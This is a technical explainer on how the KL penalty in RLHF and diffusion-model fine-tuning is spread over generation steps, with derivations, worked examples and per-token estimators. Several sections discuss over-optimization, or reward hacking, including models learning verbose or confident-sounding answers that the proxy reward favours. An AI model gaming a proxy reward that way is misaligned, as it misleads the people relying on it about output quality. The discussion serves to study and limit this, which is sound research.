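# Where along a generation process the KL penalty is spent, and why it matters

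## Generation in steps, the KL penalty and over-optimization

Developers usually train language and image models in two stages. The model first learns to imitate a large body of text or pictures. Developers then fine-tune it to produce outputs that score well with a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. This second stage is called preference fine-tuning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

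A reward model only approximates human judgement, and unrestrained training against it can produce high-scoring nonsense. Developers therefore also penalize the model being trained for departing from a frozen copy of its starting point, called the reference model. The size of the penalty depends on the KL divergence between the two. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version November 2026), Lambert describes a KL penalty against a reference as the most popular form of restraint in RLHF. Since these models build their outputs in many small steps, the penalty is a sum of many small penalties, and some steps can contribute more to it than others.

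### Generation as a chain of random steps

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A sampler then draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. These steps repeat until the sampler draws a special token that ends the text.

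A diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into an image over a number of denoising steps, often a few dozen. At each step the network estimates a slightly cleaner image, and in the random version of the procedure the sampler adds a little fresh noise to that estimate. Flow models also turn noise into an image, but they do so by following a learned velocity field. Their usual sampler is random only in its starting noise, so developers typically add noise at each step when they apply reinforcement learning.

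*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) treats denoising as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the state is the prompt plus the current noisy image, and the action is the next, less noisy image. The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores the finished image. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) points out that for text, open-source implementations of PPO, long the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, similarly assign the score of the whole response to its last token. In both cases, the model makes a series of random draws and receives a single score at the end, which does not identify the draws responsible for it.

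Diffusion papers often count time backwards, from a large number at pure noise to zero at the finished image. Here, "early" always means generated first, and "late" means generated last.

### KL divergence and the penalised objective

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a reference model answers a certain question with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time, and that after fine-tuning the model says "Yes" 90% of the time. The divergence of the new model from the reference is

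$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.529-0.161=0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

The KL divergence between identical distributions is zero. If the reference says "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time, a model that always says "Yes" has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. The order of the distributions matters. For a model that says "Yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.368 nats with the model first and 0.511 with the reference first. RLHF normally puts the trained model first, which is called reverse KL. As Lambert explains, this heavily penalizes putting probability on outputs that are unlikely under the reference. Raising the probability of one of two options from 50% to 59% gives a divergence of about 0.016 nats. Raising it from 1% to 10%, also nine percentage points, gives about 0.145, roughly nine times as much.

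The standard training objective subtracts this divergence, at a price, from the expected reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref the reference model and y a finished output. The function r is the proxy reward, the score that training maximises in place of what people want. The penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. If β is 0.1, the penalty for the shift towards "Yes" above is 0.037 units, so the shift improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than that. The objective has an exact optimum, which is the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of r/β.

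### Splitting the divergence into steps

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over texts from the trained model gives the chain rule, which *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states for language models as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

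where y with subscript <t stands for the tokens before position t. Texts of different lengths cause no trouble as long as the end-of-text token counts as part of the vocabulary, a point that *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) makes in its derivation.

The averaging uses texts that the trained model writes, so a large departure in a situation that model seldom reaches adds little to the total. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) traces this use of the trained model's texts to the order of the two distributions, because the rule samples prefixes from whichever comes first. Extending the earlier example by one step shows the effect. After "Yes" the two models continue identically, but after "No" the reference gives equal probability to two continuations, while the trained model always generates the first. That second departure measures 0.693 nats, but the trained model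 generates "No" only a tenth of the time, so it adds 0.069 to the total. The whole sequence therefore diverges by 0.368 + 0.069 = 0.437 nats, which matches a direct calculation over the finished texts.

The same arithmetic works for denoising. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) derives it for diffusion models that generate text, and notes that the starting point contributes nothing because both processes begin from the same initial distribution. Unlike a finished text, which contains every token the model drew, a finished image contains none of the intermediate noisy images, so images have two different divergences. The path KL compares whole sequences of denoising states and equals the sum over steps. The outcome KL compares only the distributions of finished images and is never larger than the path KL.

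The outcome KL can be much smaller than the path KL. For example, the first step of a two-step process might sketch a cat on the left or on the right, and the second might paint over the sketch completely. If the reference model picks each side half the time, a trained model that always sketches on the left has a path KL of 0.693 nats and an outcome KL of zero.

Fan and colleagues argued that for images the outcome KL is the one to penalise, but nobody can compute it directly because that would require summing over every possible route to a given image. They instead penalised the path KL, which is an upper bound. In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) made the same substitution, with one fixed coefficient on every step, and assumed that the result approximately solves the original problem. However, the path KL also penalises departures that don't change the final image.

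### Over-optimization and the KL budget

Over-optimization, or reward hacking, happens when the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Unlike an overfitted model, which scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones, an over-optimized model earns higher proxy rewards on new examples too. Its true quality can still fall because the proxy measures quality imperfectly.

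The usual picture of how this unfolds comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised language models against the proxies and watched the gold score. It rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning the curve fitted

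$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta'\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where α and β′ are fitted constants (β′ has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient). The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β′ − 1), and further divergence lowers it. The same formula turned out to fit methods that train directly on preference pairs with no separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality.

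The practice of describing KL divergence as something spent also owes much to this paper. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n moves a model very little. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for a thousand samples and 10 for sixty thousand. They described KL distance as "a resource to be spent" and found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for comparable gains. They also noted that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially "within a small KL budget", while other changes could increase divergence and affect neither the proxy score nor the true score.

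That remark is a reason not to take the total too seriously. In the discussion under *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a LessWrong post about the paper, one of its authors wrote that they had used KL mostly because earlier work did.

Later work has nonetheless given the budget a firmer basis. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that a model with a divergence budget of K nats, trained on M preference comparisons, can gain at most

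$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. Past a certain point, extra divergence buys nothing unless extra data comes with it. Their rule of thumb is to let K grow like ln(pM), so ten times as much preference data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. A law of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their experiments, where a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences. But K in this theorem is the divergence of whole responses. It caps the total and is silent about the steps.

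### What a step is charged and what it spends

Two quantities can vary from step to step and are often confused. The penalty coefficient at a step is how heavily training penalizes divergence at that step. The KL spend is the trained model's actual divergence at that step.

Developers set the KL coefficient. *Se-DPO* (2026), for example, writes the objective for text with a separate coefficient β_t at each position t, so that a smaller β_t lets the model depart further from the reference model at that token. How far the model actually departs is a result of training, and depends on both the coefficient and how much reward a departure can earn. With any positive coefficient, a perfectly trained model will match the reference model at steps that don't affect the final score.

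Gao and colleagues' own experiments illustrate the gap, since nearly all of their reinforcement learning runs had a penalty coefficient of zero. The divergence they plotted was spend that nobody had charged for. When they did add a penalty, it acted much like stopping the run early: the gold score at a given divergence did not improve. (They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings, and Lambert takes the other view, that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimization at a given divergence.)

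Applying the same KL penalty to every token doesn't make the model change evenly across tokens either. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, examined a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method for problems with checkable answers. DAPO has no KL penalty, so every token was free to change, yet at more than 83% of positions the trained model's next-token distribution was almost identical to the original's. The team measured this with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, so the results show that the change was uneven but don't give its size in nats of KL.

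A hard limit on KL divergence can likewise differ from the divergence actually used. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a method for reducing copyright risk that keeps each next-token distribution within a set KL divergence of a safer model's. Giving every token the same limit was wasteful, because the two models naturally agree at many tokens and the divergence allowed there goes unused. The method therefore records how much divergence each token uses and carries the remainder forward to later tokens.

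### Why a nat buys more at some steps than at others

Where the KL falls in a generation matters if a nat has different effects at different steps. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) give good reason to think it does for images. They identified features inside Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used image generator, that correspond to recognisable things such as a dog or a cartoon style. They then amplified or suppressed those features at different stages of a 50-step generation.

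Early interventions could change the composition, confining a dog, a book or a bee to a chosen quarter of the picture. In the middle stage, the same intervention no longer moved objects but could change the style. In the final stage, even strong interventions produced only small changes of texture. The layout was partly settled before the first denoising step had finished, since the network's internal activity at that point could be used to predict roughly where objects would appear. The experiment did not measure the interventions in nats, so it cannot show how the effect of a given amount of divergence differs between early and late steps.

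In text, two changes can add exactly the same KL and have very different effects. In the earlier example, moving the opening word from an even split to 90% "Yes" added 0.368 nats. Suppose that later in the answer the model has written "organi" and the reference is evenly split between the endings "sation" and "zation". Moving that split to 90% "zation" also adds 0.368 nats. A uniform penalty penalizes both changes equally, although the first reverses the advice that many users receive and the second changes a spelling.

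Real word endings are mostly far more predictable than this one. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the token entropy (how uncertain the model is about the next token) of more than a million tokens that a reasoning model produced on competition mathematics. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats. The most predictable tokens tended to finish a word or an expression, and the least predictable were words like "however", "suppose" and "because", where the argument could change direction. Such words can occur anywhere in a text, so importance does not follow position as neatly as it seems to in images. Disturbing the predictable tokens can still do harm, since the model could lapse into nonsense when Wang and colleagues made the sampler more random at those tokens alone.

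The chain rule can also separate a decision from its wording. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) groups all texts that amount to the same action, and splits the total divergence into the divergence over actions plus the average divergence over wordings given the action. If the reward depends only on the action, the best policy keeps the reference's distribution over wordings for each action and diverges only in how often it chooses each action. Learned reward models seldom depend only on the action. Lambert mentions models that learned to give verbose, confident-sounding answers, or to repeat rare tokens, because the reward model scored them highly. Training against such a proxy can raise the reward by spending divergence on wording that doesn't improve the answer.

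## What a uniform penalty coefficient produces, and what a varying one changes

The usual objective penalizes each nat of KL divergence equally at every step. If training fully optimizes this objective, the resulting model has an exact formula, which shows where in the generation process it departs from the reference model and what happens when the penalty coefficient varies between steps.

### Working backwards from the reward

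Number the steps 1 to T. Let s_t be everything the model has to go on before step t: the prompt plus the tokens so far, or the prompt plus the current noisy image. Then s_{T+1} is the finished output. With a coefficient β_t at step t, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(s_{T+1})-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

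The last step is the easiest to solve, because nothing follows it. From a given s_T, the model needs a distribution q over finished outputs that maximises expected reward minus β_T times the divergence from the reference. An identity in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) settles the matter:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^{*}),\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

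Here p* is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z, so that the probabilities sum to one. The choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p*. So p* is the best choice, and it achieves β ln Z.

That number is the soft value of s_T. It is the expected reward from s_T onwards under the best policy, minus the penalties still to come. The step before then poses the same problem with the soft value in place of the reward, and so on back to the start:

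$$V_{T+1}=r,\qquad V_t(s_t)=\beta_t\ln\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\Big[e^{V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})/\beta_t}\,\Big|\,s_t\Big]$$

$$\pi^{*}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-V_t(s_t)}{\beta_t}\right)$$

The best model therefore starts from the reference's probabilities at each step and raises the probability of continuations whose soft value is higher than the current state's. A smaller β_t makes this increase larger.

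This recursion is older than preference fine-tuning. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, derived it for decision trees with a separate coefficient at every node. They were modelling decision-makers with limited computing power, and the inverse of a coefficient corresponded roughly to the number of options the decision-maker could sample before picking the best. Two limits from their paper are useful here. As β_t approaches zero, divergence becomes free and the soft value becomes the best value reachable from s_t. As β_t grows without limit, the step freezes: the model copies the reference there, and the soft value becomes a plain average. (They also allowed negative coefficients, which turn a step into an opponent's move.)

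Physicists call the solution with unequal coefficients a multiscale measure. Camilli, Contucci and Mingione (2025), in *From entropic constraints to reinforced processes*, proved that it is the only optimum when all the coefficients are positive. They worked with entropy, which amounts to measuring divergence from a uniform reference. *Chaining Meets Chain Rule* (2019) had already used a similar optimum to regularise the weights of neural networks, calling the list of coefficients a "temperature vector". Many of these papers write β for the reciprocal of the coefficient, but here β is always the coefficient itself, the penalty per nat of divergence.

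### A two-step example

Suppose a model first chooses between two kinds of output, A and B, and then fills in the details. The reference model picks each kind half the time. With the details it fills in, the reward is 1 with probability 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.30.

Set β to 0.5 at both steps. A rewarded output then has a weight of exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, and an unrewarded one has a weight of 1. Averaging over the reference model's details gives

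- for kind A, 0.5 × 7.39 + 0.5 = 4.19, and a soft value of 0.5 × ln 4.19 = 0.717;
- for kind B, 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 = 1.64, and a soft value of 0.5 × ln 1.64 = 0.247.

At the first step, the best model chooses A with probability 4.19/(4.19 + 1.64), or about 72%. At the second step, it raises the chance of a reward from 0.50 to 0.88 in kind A and from 0.10 to 0.45 in kind B. Its expected reward is 0.72 × 0.88 + 0.28 × 0.45 = 0.76.

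With the same penalty coefficient at both steps, the first step diverges from the reference by 0.10 nats and the second by 0.35 on average, for a total of 0.45.

Freezing the first step and leaving the second as it was keeps kind A at 50% and lowers the expected reward to about 0.67. The KL divergence is 0.37 nats, all of it from the details.

### When the soft values cancel

Dividing the best model's probability for a whole sequence by the reference's leaves the product of the factors exp((V_{t+1} − V_t)/β_t). If every β_t is the same, the exponents add up to (V_2 − V_1) + (V_3 − V_2) + … + (r − V_T), all over β. Every intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

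$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{sequence})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{sequence})}=\exp\!\left(\frac{r-V_1}{\beta}\right)$$

This distribution, known as the tilted distribution, is the exact optimum of the standard objective. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) proves this for denoising by the same cancellation and gives a continuous-time version. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) states that solving the step-by-step problem with one coefficient throughout yields exactly the tilted distribution over finished images.

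Tilting the distribution multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends only on the output's reward. In the example, this factor is 2.53 for every rewarded output, whether of kind A or kind B, and 0.34 for every unrewarded output.

With unequal coefficients, something is left over:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{sequence})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{sequence})}=\frac{r}{\beta_T}-\frac{V_1}{\beta_1}+\sum_{t=2}^{T}V_t(s_t)\left(\frac{1}{\beta_{t-1}}-\frac{1}{\beta_t}\right)$$

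The sum at the end depends on the intermediate states an output passed through. If the penalty coefficient is lower at an early step than at the next one, the bracket is positive, and outputs that passed through promising intermediate states get a larger boost than their own reward would give them. A higher coefficient at the early step reduces the boost for these outputs.

Doubling the first coefficient in the example to 1 changes the weights 4.19 and 1.64 to their square roots, 2.05 and 1.28, so kind A gets 62% instead of 72%. *Maximum Multiscale Entropy and Neural Network Regularization* (2020) describes a change of coefficient between levels as raising a distribution to a power, which here is one half. Rewarded outputs of kind A are now 2.17 times as likely as under the reference, and rewarded outputs of kind B are 3.47 times as likely, although their rewards are identical.

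The cancellation also only happens if training scores each intermediate state by its soft value. In *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026) proposed scoring each step instead by how much it raises the expected reward if the reference model completes the rest. They wanted a target that does not depend on the model being trained, since the usual target is hard to track. With that score and a coefficient of 0.5 throughout, the example gives kind A 69% instead of 72%, so the method's optimum is not the tilted distribution even though its coefficients are equal.

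Fan and colleagues introduced a similar discrepancy when they simplified their training rule. The exact gradient of the summed penalty includes a term for how early steps affect later divergence. They dropped this term to save computation and found that the simplified rule worked well. In the two-step example, training to convergence with that rule would settle at 70% for kind A. Both discrepancies are small here because the second step's penalty differs little between the two kinds.

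### Equal prices, unequal spending

How much a step spends depends on how much is at stake there. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives the exact rate. As 1/β rises from zero, the divergence of a tilted distribution grows at a rate of 1/β times the variance of the score that does the tilting. If β is large, that variance has hardly moved from its value under the reference, and adding up the growth gives

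$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[V_{t+1}\mid s_t\big]}{2\beta^{2}}$$

If the next soft value is the same whatever the model draws, its variance is zero and the model gains nothing by diverging. Most of the divergence occurs at a single draw if that draw determines most of the reward. A calculation in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) implies that the formula is exact for normally distributed scores, because tilting leaves their variance unchanged.

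At large β, the soft value approaches the expected reward when the reference model completes the output, so each step's share of the KL penalty approaches its share of the reward's variance. In the example, the first step moves the expected reward to 0.5 or 0.1, which has a variance of 0.04. The second step adds an average variance of 0.17. The total is 0.21, the variance of a reward given 30% of the time, so about a fifth of the penalty should fall on the first step.

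Even at a coefficient of 0.5, which is not especially large, the approximation gives 0.08 and 0.34 nats, close to the true figures of 0.10 and 0.35. It fails when β becomes very small, because the formula grows without limit while the example's true total can never exceed ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, the total when every output earns the reward.

*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) uses an expansion to estimate that, when the penalty coefficient β is large, the expected reward rises by about the reward's variance divided by β. Halving a large β therefore roughly doubles the gain in reward, but it also roughly quadruples the KL divergence.

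This account does not depend on a word's position. In a long text with one decisive word in the middle, the KL divergence would be concentrated on that word, even though the coefficient is the same for every word. Where it is concentrated in real language models has to be measured.

### The most proxy reward for a given total

The uneven distribution of KL under a uniform coefficient also gives the highest expected reward for that total path KL. A model with the same path KL but a higher expected reward would have a higher value of expected reward minus β times path KL, which is impossible because the uniform optimum maximises that quantity.

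*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) shows that, among all distributions with a given expected reward, the tilted one has the least divergence from the reference. The divergence of any other such distribution from the reference exceeds that minimum by exactly its divergence from the tilted one. In the example, the model with a frozen first step reaches a reward of 0.67 with a divergence of 0.37 nats, while a uniform coefficient of about 0.65 reaches the same reward with 0.28 nats.

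At the optimum for any schedule of coefficients, a small increase in divergence at step t raises the reward by β_t per nat. Otherwise the model could do better by diverging more or less at that step. So when the coefficients differ, moving a little divergence from a step with a low coefficient to one with a high coefficient raises the reward without changing the total divergence. No such improvement is possible when the coefficients are equal.

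The following figures for the two-step example compare each schedule with the best reward that any model could earn for the same total divergence.

| Coefficients (step 1, step 2) | Share of kind A | Expected reward | Nats at step 1 | Nats at step 2 | Total nats | Best reward for that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 72% | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 1, 0.5 | 62% | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
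| 0.25, 0.5 | 87% | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Frozen, 0.5 | 50% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Frozen, 0.45 | 50% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

A higher reward alone is not evidence that a schedule is better than a uniform coefficient. The model with a lower penalty coefficient on the first step gets a reward of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the uniform model, but it also uses 0.64 nats of KL instead of 0.45. A lower uniform coefficient would have produced a reward of 0.84 at 0.64 nats.

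The table also shows that a mild schedule can lose little reward. Making the first coefficient twice the second lowers the reward by about 0.01. For small departures from the uniform optimum, the loss grows with the square of the departure, so another modest benefit could easily outweigh it.

### Path KL and outcome KL

All of this counts nats of path KL, which for images is only an upper bound on the outcome KL. Fan and colleagues proved the bound for models that start from the same distribution of noise:

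$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where x is the finished image. Their proof has two parts. Throwing away information can never make two distributions easier to tell apart, so comparing only the last images cannot give a larger divergence than comparing whole sequences. The chain rule then turns the divergence of whole sequences into the sum over steps.

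The chain rule also gives the size of the gap between the path KL and the outcome KL. If we treat the finished image as generated first and its history of noisy states as generated afterwards, the path KL equals the outcome KL plus the average divergence between the two models' distributions over histories for the same finished image. This extra term penalizes a model whenever it produces images that are likely under the reference model but reaches them through noisy states that are unlikely under it.

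With a uniform coefficient, the path KL equals the outcome KL at the optimum. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* includes a theorem that the optimal model keeps the reference's distribution over each state given the one that follows it, so the two models have the same distribution over histories for any given image. The match that Cheng and colleagues assumed to be approximate is therefore exact under perfect training, provided that the model can also change how it draws its starting noise.

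In practice, fine-tuning usually cannot change the distribution of the starting noise. Fan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both draw it from a fixed normal distribution, which amounts to an infinite coefficient on the first draw. If some starting noises lead to better images than others, then, as in the example with the frozen first step, equal coefficients on the remaining steps do not produce the tilted distribution. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024) describes how to estimate the soft value of each starting noise by running the reference model from it several times and averaging the exponentiated rewards. Another remedy is to add so much noise during generation that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise.

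The gap between path KL and outcome KL can make an uneven schedule look worse than it is. Suppose the second step of the example erases the choice of kind, so the finished picture shows only whether it earned the reward. The model with a frozen first step still has a path KL of 0.37 nats, which is wasteful by that measure. But its outcome KL, which measures how much the finished pictures changed, is 0.28 nats, the least possible for a reward of 0.67.

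The tilted distribution also earns the most reward for a given KL divergence between finished pictures, so an uneven schedule can match a uniform one on this measure but never beat it. For text, KL over the generation process equals KL over the finished output, so any KL an uneven schedule wastes by the first measure is also wasted by the second.

### What can justify unequal coefficients

The case for a uniform coefficient is only as good as the reward it maximises. Let u be the true quality of an output and r its proxy reward. For large coefficients, a result by Camilli and colleagues on how multiscale measures respond to small changes implies that the average true quality rises by

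$$\sum_t \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(u,r)}{\beta_t},\qquad\text{at a cost of}\qquad\sum_t\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(r)}{2\beta_t^{2}}\;\text{ nats}$$

Here Var_t(r) is the variance in expected proxy reward that step t resolves, and Cov_t(u, r) is the covariance between what the step settles about true quality and what it settles about the proxy. Maximising the first sum for a fixed second sum gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta_t}\;\propto\;\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(u,r)}{\mathrm{Var}_t(r)}$$

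The right-hand side is a regression slope, the gain in true quality per unit of proxy reward at that step. A perfect proxy has a slope of 1 at every step, which gives the uniform coefficient. A step with half the slope should have twice the coefficient, and a step with a zero or negative slope should be frozen.

Suppose people's true ratings in the two-step example average 0.5 for kind A and 0.1 for kind B, whatever the details, and the reward model's scores for the details are pure noise. The uniform model then raises true quality from 0.30 to only 0.39, because it spends 0.35 of its 0.45 nats on details. Spending all 0.45 nats on the first step would bring kind A to 93% and true quality to 0.47. The proxy reward would also be 0.47, compared with 0.76 for the uniform model, so anyone watching the training score would prefer the worse model. But developers seldom know how a reward model's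 errors are distributed over steps, and a schedule based on a wrong guess would lose proxy reward and gain nothing.

Preserving variety is a different reason to vary the coefficient, and it can apply even when the reward is perfect. The uniform model cuts kind B from 50% to 28% of outputs. A developer who wants the kinds to stay balanced can raise the coefficient at the first step. In Camilli and colleagues' theorem, unequal coefficients arise from maximizing overall entropy while fixing both the average reward and the entropy at a particular level. A schedule of coefficients is therefore the exact solution when a developer requires a certain amount of variety at certain steps. In the table, keeping the kinds evenly balanced at 0.45 nats lowers the reward by 0.06.

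Varying the coefficient makes sense only when the goal is to preserve a specific sort of variety, because a uniform penalty is already the best way to stay close to the reference model's full range of outputs. A lower coefficient on the first step reduces that variety. With coefficients of 0.25 on the first step and 0.5 on the second, kind B falls to 13%.

The remaining reason comes from training. The recursion assumes exact soft values, which no one can compute for a real image generator. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares the estimates that existing methods use instead. At early steps, methods that follow the gradient of the reward have to guess the finished image from a very noisy one, which badly biases their estimates. Methods that use only the final score give unbiased estimates, but these become noisier towards the end of generation. Lee and colleagues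 interpret the uneven step weights in many published methods as compensation for these weaknesses.

In their formulation, multiplying the reward signal at a step by a weight changes the target in the same way as dividing that step's KL coefficient by the weight. Using a smaller weight where the estimate is poor can help a real training run by reducing noise, even if the developer wants the ordinary tilted distribution. But the weights also change the target, so with better estimates they would steer training accurately towards a distribution the developer did not intend.

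## How the per-token penalty is computed in language model training

The chain rule and the exact optimum both average over every text a model might write. A training run samples only a few texts per prompt, and developers compute the penalty in several ways from each token's probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. The choice affects which tokens are penalized, even when the coefficient β is the same everywhere.

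### One training update

An update begins with the model in training writing several responses to each prompt. A reward model, or a program that checks answers, scores each finished response. The frozen reference model then processes the same text to find the probability it would have given each token. The log-ratio at position t is

$$\delta_t=\ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

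The log-ratio is positive where the trained model gives the token a higher probability than the reference does, and negative where it gives a lower one. Its average over tokens drawn from the trained model at that position is exactly the KL divergence there.

Each token then gets a weight. A positive weight makes the token more likely in that context after the update, and a negative weight makes it less likely. The traditional method, standard in PPO for language models, puts the penalty inside the reward. It subtracts βδ_t at every token and adds the response's score at the last one. A token's weight is the total from that token onwards:

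$$w_t=r-\beta\sum_{s=t}^{T}\delta_s$$

The weight for the token at position t leaves out earlier log-ratios because a token cannot change what came before it. Suppose a three-token response has a reward of 1, log-ratios of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.6, and a β of 0.1. The first token's weight includes all three log-ratios, so it is 1 − 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.1 + 0.6) = 0.91. The second token's weight includes the last two, which gives 0.95, and the third token's includes only the last, which gives 0.94. In practice, algorithms also subtract a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt, which reduces noise without changing the average update. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) confirms that this method gives an unbiased gradient, meaning that the penalty's part of the update, averaged over many samples, follows the true slope of the KL divergence between whole responses.

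GRPO, the method DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, instead usually adds a separate KL penalty for each token to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The software differentiates the penalty with the sampled text held fixed. If it did so correctly for each token, the weights in the three-token example would be 0.96, 1.01 and 0.94, because only a token's own log-ratio would count against it.

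### What k1, k2 and k3 estimate

The penalty in the loss is an estimate of the KL divergence from a single sampled token. Three estimates, which John Schulman set out in a blog post, are in common use:

$$k_1=\delta,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\delta^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-\delta}+\delta-1$$

In the earlier example, the reference answered "Yes" half the time and the trained model 90% of the time, a divergence of 0.368 nats. The table gives each estimate for each word the model might draw. The last column gives the average slope the software computes with respect to the probability of "Yes".

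| Estimate | If "Yes" | If "No" | Average value | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 2.20 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 4.44 |
| Exact KL | | | 0.368 | 2.20 |

Both k1 and k3 are unbiased estimates of the KL divergence, but only k2 has an unbiased gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the general proofs. The gradients of k1 and k3 are biased because the KL divergence depends on the model through both the log-ratios and how often the model draws each token, and differentiating an estimate with the sample held fixed captures only the first dependence.

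For k1, the result is added noise and no penalty. Tang and Munos tested this in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, using a toy model that chooses among 100 options. The training was supposed to bring the model closer to the reference, but the model drifted further away.

The k3 estimate does restrain the model, but by accident. Its extra term, e^(−δ) − 1, is there to reduce noise and averages to zero, but the term's gradient does not, and that gradient supplies the whole penalty. It penalizes the KL divergence with the reference model as the first argument, often called forward KL.

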